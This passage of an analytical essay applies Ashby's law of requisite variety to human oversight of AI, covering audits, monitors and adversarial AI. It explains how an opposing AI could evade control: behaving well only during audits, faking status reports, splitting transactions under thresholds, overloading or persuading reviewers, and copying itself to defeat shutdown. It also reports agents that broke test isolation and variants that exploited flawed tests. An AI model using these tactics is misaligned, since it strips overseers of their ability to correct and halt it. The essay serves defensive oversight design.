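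Misplaced trust also makes reviewers check less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which reviewers checked drafts with an actual error rate of 30%. When they were told the true rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews. When they were told it was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases instead of none. The reviewers were able to find the errors, since they corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. Planted errors can make reviewers seem better at detection than they are, so they might catch a smaller share of natural errors.

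### Whether checking takes less variety than doing the work

Joshua Gans's remark about machines facing their own control problem suggests that delegation could repeat the problem forever. That need not happen if each level requires much less supervision than it supplies. Suppose an AI's monitors have to supply 19,900 bits a second, and each level of oversight needs a hundredth as much information from the level above as it supplies. The monitors then need 199 bits a second from a second set of monitors, which need about two from people. If each level needed as much information as it supplied, adding levels would not reduce the amount people had to provide.

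A simple regulator takes less work to check. The bold strategy faces only nine disturbances and always responds to each in the same way, so somebody could test it completely in nine trials and then leave it to handle millions more. An AI monitor has too many possible inputs to test them all, so overseers have to rely on a sample.

*Counting the Bandages* recommends about 3/q clean audits before anyone skips review, where q is the highest acceptable error rate. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of 300 clean audits in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a run of 300 is fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%.

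| Highest acceptable error rate | Clean audits needed | Errors per million decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 |

The number of audits doesn't depend on how many decisions the monitor will make later, so for ordinary mistakes, checking can take far less human effort than doing the work. But if a monitor must fail less than once in a million decisions, people would have to check three million cases first, which would take the 100 reviewers in the earlier example 600 days. The audits must also resemble the monitor's later work, and if its developer changes it substantially, the audits should start again.

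Sampling doesn't use a monitor's internal structure, and overseers can do better when they can use it. Ashby considers a machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible values, which gives about 10⁷⁰ combinations, far too many to try. But if each input affects a separate part and people can test the parts separately, they need at most 50 × 25 = 1,250 trials. He concludes that builders of a large regulator should make it from separable parts if they can. A large neural network is difficult to check this way because its parts interact.

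Finding a single fault can be even quicker. Ashby imagines searching for one atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. Testing a million atoms a second would take hopelessly long, but repeatedly asking which half contains the atom would take just over four minutes at one question a second. Overseers could find one faulty rule among a million with about 20 such questions, provided a test can show which half contains the fault. The method would fail for a fault that appears only when rules from both halves act together.

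Some tasks also have answers that are easy to check. Finding two large prime numbers from their product can be extremely hard, but checking a proposed answer only requires multiplying them, so overseers need little trust in an AI that supplies such answers. Checking that a long program contains no harmful behaviour is much harder. Whether checking reduces the variety overseers need therefore depends on the kind of task they delegate.

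### When constraints remove useful responses

Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which overseers can make a delegate easier to trust by restricting what it may do, but these restrictions also tend to reduce its effective variety. They warn that near-perfect alignment can leave a system unable to adapt to disturbances, and give the example of knowledge workers, who may need considerable freedom to find the best solution to a complex problem. A manager who restricts them too tightly can lose control of the larger goal.

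A constraint worsens regulation only when it removes a response that the delegate needs and cannot replace. In the nine-disturbance table, where outcomes 0, 1 and 2 are acceptable, overseers can forbid every response except 0, 3 and 6 without worsening regulation. Forbidding 6 as well worsens it as much as losing 6 by accident.

Chin and colleagues note that alignment sometimes requires more variety instead, and they illustrate the trade-off with examples but don't measure it. Overseers may not know which responses an AI monitor will need. A monitor that can only raise an alarm is relatively easy to restrict, but people have to answer every alarm. One that can shut down computers, change permissions and rewrite code could do more without human help, but it could also do more damage if it went wrong.

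Delegation can also reduce the variety of the people who are supposed to check or replace the delegate. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials in which researchers gave people an AI assistant, then removed it without warning. In a test on fractions, those people solved 57% of the problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. The financial technology company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI was handling two thirds of its customer service chats, and it reduced its workforce. It later admitted it had gone too far and resumed hiring. Klarna could recruit people who already knew how to answer customers, but an organisation that lets its only experts lose their skills may find nobody to hire.

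## When the disturbance comes from an opponent

An organisation that delegates regulation to machines can test them on past disturbances, and the tests are informative as long as future disturbances resemble past ones. A defender of the impossibility reading can object that a capable AI's actions need not resemble past disturbances. Unlike the weather that a thermostat responds to, a capable AI may work out how its regulator behaves and then choose an action for which the regulator has no good response.

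In 1950, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, asked whether the disorder that scientists struggle against is a Manichaean devil, a force opposed to order, or an Augustinian devil, which is just the absence of order (quoted in *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*). A Manichaean devil bluffs, and changes its methods when somebody sees through them. An Augustinian devil may be very hard to understand, but it doesn't change its behaviour to avoid being understood. Most of the replies to the impossibility reading are easier to defend if the AI resembles an Augustinian devil.

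### One gap is enough

Suppose again that outcomes 0, 1 and 2 are acceptable in the nine-disturbance table, and that R has lost response 6, the only one of its three responses that deals with disturbances 3, 4 and 5. When all nine disturbances are equally likely, R fails one time in three. An opponent who knows this plays disturbance 3 every time, so R always fails.

With all three responses, R never fails against random disturbances or against the opponent, even if the opponent knows R's strategy.

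Each gap that R closes lowers its failure rate when disturbances are random, but an informed opponent can choose any gap that remains. Against such an opponent, a regulator that can handle 999,999 disturbances out of a million does no better than one that can handle half of them, and only complete coverage helps. Chin and colleagues mention the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that arguably worked as designed where they stood, but which Germany bypassed through Belgium. They also describe a commander who has enough troops, but in the wrong place, and whose enemy exploits how slowly they move. A gap can therefore come from an earlier commitment as well as from a shortage of responses.

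An opponent who doesn't know which disturbance gets past R has to search for it. If one in a million does, trying them in random order takes about 500,000 attempts on average. That is almost a year at one attempt a minute, but about eight minutes at 1,000 a second.

However, the overseers may notice the attempts. Suppose they have a 10% chance of noticing each one and halt the AI as soon as they do. An AI that needs 20 attempts must then go unnoticed every time to finish its search, and it has only a 12% chance of doing so. It would avoid this risk if it could practise unobserved on a copy of the regulator.

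A regulator that cannot counter every disturbance may be able to hide which ones it would miss. Suppose R can keep only two of its three responses ready on any day. If it secretly chooses at random which one to leave out, the opponent cannot know which disturbances will succeed.

| Responses R has ready | Failures against random disturbances | Failures against an opponent who knows R's method |
|---|---|---|
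| 0, 3 and 6 | none | none |
| always 0 and 3 | 1 in 3 | all |
| two of the three, chosen secretly each day | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |

The secret choice makes the opponent no more dangerous than random disturbances. That is still far too dangerous if one failure does permanent harm.

If a guard passes a door every three minutes, an intruder who needs two and a half minutes can start just after the guard has gone and always finish. If the guard came at random times, still averaging one visit every three minutes, the intruder would finish undisturbed only about 43% of the time. For ordinary faults, regular inspections are better because they prevent long gaps. Overseers who face both faults and opponents could vary the time between inspections but set a maximum.

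### Averages can hide the gap

Ashby's counting argument already allows for a hostile D. If R has an acceptable reply in every row, R succeeds no matter who chooses the row or why.

The entropy version depends on how often each disturbance occurs, and this can make a complete failure look like perfect regulation. Suppose R lacks response 6 and answers disturbance 3 with response 0. If the opponent plays 3 every time, the disturbance and the outcome both have zero entropy, but the outcome is always 3, which is bad.

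The information needed for an acceptable outcome also depends on these probabilities. Suppose that in the past 99% of disturbances were 0, 1 or 2. Always using response 0 would have succeeded 99% of the time. If the other six disturbances were equally likely, identifying which group each disturbance belonged to (0 to 2, 3 to 5 or 6 to 8) would have taken only about 0.09 bits per disturbance. An opponent could instead choose among the nine disturbances at random. Responding without information about the disturbance would then succeed only one third of the time, and certain success would require 1.58 bits per disturbance.

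The opponent cannot reduce the blind chance any further, because R can choose among responses 0, 3 and 6 at random and succeed one time in three against every disturbance. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the opponent's best mixture and R's best mixture give the same chance of success in any finite game of this kind. The bound on information therefore still holds against an opponent, but the overseers have to calculate it for the worst distribution of disturbances instead of the usual one.

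Averages over random faults can mislead overseers in other ways:

- **Lost reports.** If errors double at each step, R can lose one report in ten at random and still keep the average squared error finite. An opponent who can block ten reports in every hundred can block ten in a row, which lets an error of 2W grow to 3,071W.
- **Monitors that make different mistakes.** Suppose there are 10,000 harmful actions and two monitors each miss a tenth of them, independently. About 100 actions get past both, and an opponent needs only one. With five such monitors, the expected number falls to 0.1, so there is probably no gap left, as long as the mistakes really are independent.
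- **Clean audits.** Even a long run of clean audits is not evidence about an AI that can recognise an audit and behave well until it is over.

Some guarantees hold even when an opponent chooses the disturbances. The two-bit strategy for correcting errors keeps the error within 2W for every sequence of disturbances between −W and W, including one the opponent chooses after watching R. The opponent can still keep the error near that limit. This part of the reply from error correction applies unless the opponent can exceed W, interfere with the reports or change what the corrections do.

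### Changing the table

In Ashby's game, D chooses a row but cannot alter the cells. An AI that works on the same computers and machines as its overseers may be able to alter them. Suppose it adds 1 to every sum before the division by 9. R still sees each disturbance and follows the bold strategy with responses 0, 3 and 6, but the outcomes are now 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0, 1 and 2. There are still three outcomes, and their entropy is unchanged if the disturbances are equally likely. But R now fails for disturbances 2, 5 and 8, so an opponent can win every time by playing one of these.

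This weakens the reply that a few responses can keep outcomes inside an acceptable set, which assumes the overseers know what each response does. Halting the AI relies on the same assumption. If a copy is running on somebody else's computer, pressing the switch no longer guarantees that the outcome is "off".

Changing the table can also make the regulator's corrections increase the error. In the two-bit strategy, R subtracts 3W from an error that has grown to between 2W and 4W. If an opponent reverses the control so that R adds 3W instead, the error ends up between 5W and 7W, which is worse than if R had done nothing.

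R can recover from the altered sums without any new responses if it learns about the change. Response 0 now works for disturbances 8, 0 and 1, response 6 for 2, 3 and 4, and response 3 for 5, 6 and 7. Overseers therefore need to keep checking what their responses do, using evidence that the AI cannot alter. For example, after cutting the power to a machine, they could check in person that it has stopped instead of relying on a status screen, which an AI might be able to change.

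Putting the most important responses out of the AI's reach is safer still. An AI cannot use software to change how a hand-operated circuit breaker works. Such a breaker restores the reply for machines on its circuit, but not for copies of the AI elsewhere, which the overseers would have to prevent or find by other means.

### Making one disturbance look like another

An opponent can also mislead R about which row of the table it is in, without changing the table itself. Heylighen and Joslyn stress that R has to know which action to choose. If the opponent disguises the disturbance, R no longer knows this.

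Suppose R has all three responses, but the opponent can make disturbance 3 look exactly like disturbance 0. R then uses response 0, and the outcome is 3, so an opponent who always plays the disguised 3 succeeds every time. If the nine disturbances were equally likely, this disguise would reduce the information that R's response carries about the disturbance from 1.58 bits to 1.53, and a designer who looked only at these figures might decide that the loss was negligible.

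Opponents pose the greatest problem for the reply that overseers can sort disturbances into a few groups and ignore other details. If overseers sense only the group, an opponent has less to fake. For example, if a bank's overseers classify an AI's payments by size and look closely only at large ones, the AI can split a large transfer into hundreds of small ones. The grouping may have worked well for years with customers who had no reason to split their payments.

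The reply would hold again if the overseers had measurements that the AI cannot influence, or several different measurements that it would have to fake consistently. The bank could add up all payments to the same recipient, whatever their size. The AI might then use several recipients, so the overseers would also have to find out which accounts belong together.

R could also use a response that is acceptable under both interpretations of a report. None of the responses from 0 to 8 works for both disturbance 0 and disturbance 3, but halting the system does if "off" is acceptable. R could halt the system whenever the report indicates disturbance 0. With random disturbances, this would happen one time in nine. An opponent who could cause that report every time could keep the system off permanently, which would be safe but would prevent the overseers from using it.

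### Acting on the regulator

The regulator in Ashby's table is always ready for the next move, but real overseers get tired, and an opponent can persuade, threaten or overload them. Chin and colleagues give the example of a company that can answer one freedom of information request but may miss the legal deadline if 1,000 arrive at once. An AI could overload its reviewers in the same way by sending thousands of trivial questions along with one that matters. If the reviewers always answered the oldest questions first, the AI could exploit this by sending the important one last.

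An opponent may also provoke a response that does more harm than the original disturbance. Chin and colleagues imagine a government whose AI monitoring system on a tense border becomes unreliable. The government sends in troops while engineers repair the system, and the neighbouring state takes this as a sign of attack. In their example the fault is an accident, but an opponent could cause it deliberately.

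These powers are a particular problem for the reply that people can delegate regulation to machines. An AI monitor has to read the other AI's output, which may be designed to mislead it. Chin and colleagues cite research on "AI agent traps", in which an agent's digital surroundings exploit its weaknesses and make it do things nobody intended. If an organisation runs 1,000 copies of one monitor, a text that misleads one copy will probably mislead them all.

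Persuasion also weakens the reply from the acceptable set, because an AI could talk its overseers into redrawing the set to include outcome 3.

Several measures would help restore these replies:

- A limit on how many questions the AI may send would prevent it from overloading the reviewers.
- Monitors of different designs would force it to mislead each one separately.
- People who never communicate with the AI could decide what counts as acceptable.
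- If any one of five people could halt the system, an AI would have to persuade or disable all five.

The drawback of the last measure is that any one of the five could also halt the system by mistake or because the AI had frightened them into it. The limit on questions also has a drawback, since an honest AI might reach it on a day when it had unusually many serious problems to report.

### Whether a given AI is an opponent

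The rejoinder is a good reason to distrust average failure rates, but the law of requisite variety does not imply that an AI can alter a circuit breaker, fake a report or persuade a reviewer. That depends on the AI's abilities, permissions and surroundings. Engineers can investigate each of these, even if they cannot always settle the question.

The size of the AI's repertoire also doesn't settle whether overseers can control it. A system with only two actions (one bit of variety) is a serious threat if one of them disables its regulator, while a system with a million actions (about 20 bits) is harmless if the overseers have an acceptable response to each and the AI cannot interfere. Someone may still conclude from the AI's ability to subvert its overseers that they cannot control it, but that conclusion rests mostly on the evidence about that ability and very little on premise 2.

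The AI's aims matter as much as its abilities. Chin and colleagues call two goals aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, misaligned if it endangers the other, and irrelevant if it has no effect. They compare goals only where they affect each other, so a delivery company needn't worry about a driver who learns the guitar in the evenings. They also point out that one party can gain control without another losing any.

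An AI with compatible aims may know as much about its regulator as an opponent does. Suppose two AIs have the same variety of possible actions, and both know that R has lost response 6. An opponent would play disturbance 3, and R would always fail. An AI that wanted acceptable outcomes would avoid disturbances 3, 4 and 5, or warn R about the gap. If that AI could choose every disturbance, R would never fail, even with only two responses.

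The defender can answer that overseers may not know which kind of AI they have. A system whose aims are compatible with theirs in most situations may still work against them in a few. It may also exploit a gap without intending to defeat them. Suppose developers train 1,000 variants of a system and keep the one that scores best on a test. If each variant independently has a 1% chance of getting a perfect score by exploiting a flaw in the test, the chance that at least one does so is above 99.99%. The developers are then very likely to choose a variant that exploits the flaw, even though no variant has studied them.

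A boundary around an AI can fail under the same kind of pressure. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents attacked an outside company in July 2026, apparently to learn how the scoring worked in a test where OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The incident shows that an AI can act like an opponent while pursuing a good score, and that a developer's intention to isolate a system is poor evidence that it is isolated. It does not show that every boundary has a gap.

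Overseers who assume that a boundary is complete leave every action beyond it out of D, so they may have no response ready if an opponent finds a gap. A year of ordinary use without a breach is weak evidence that there is no gap, because ordinary users seldom look for one. Overseers would learn more from people or machines that deliberately try to get out, and they need a second line of defence wherever one escape could do permanent harm.
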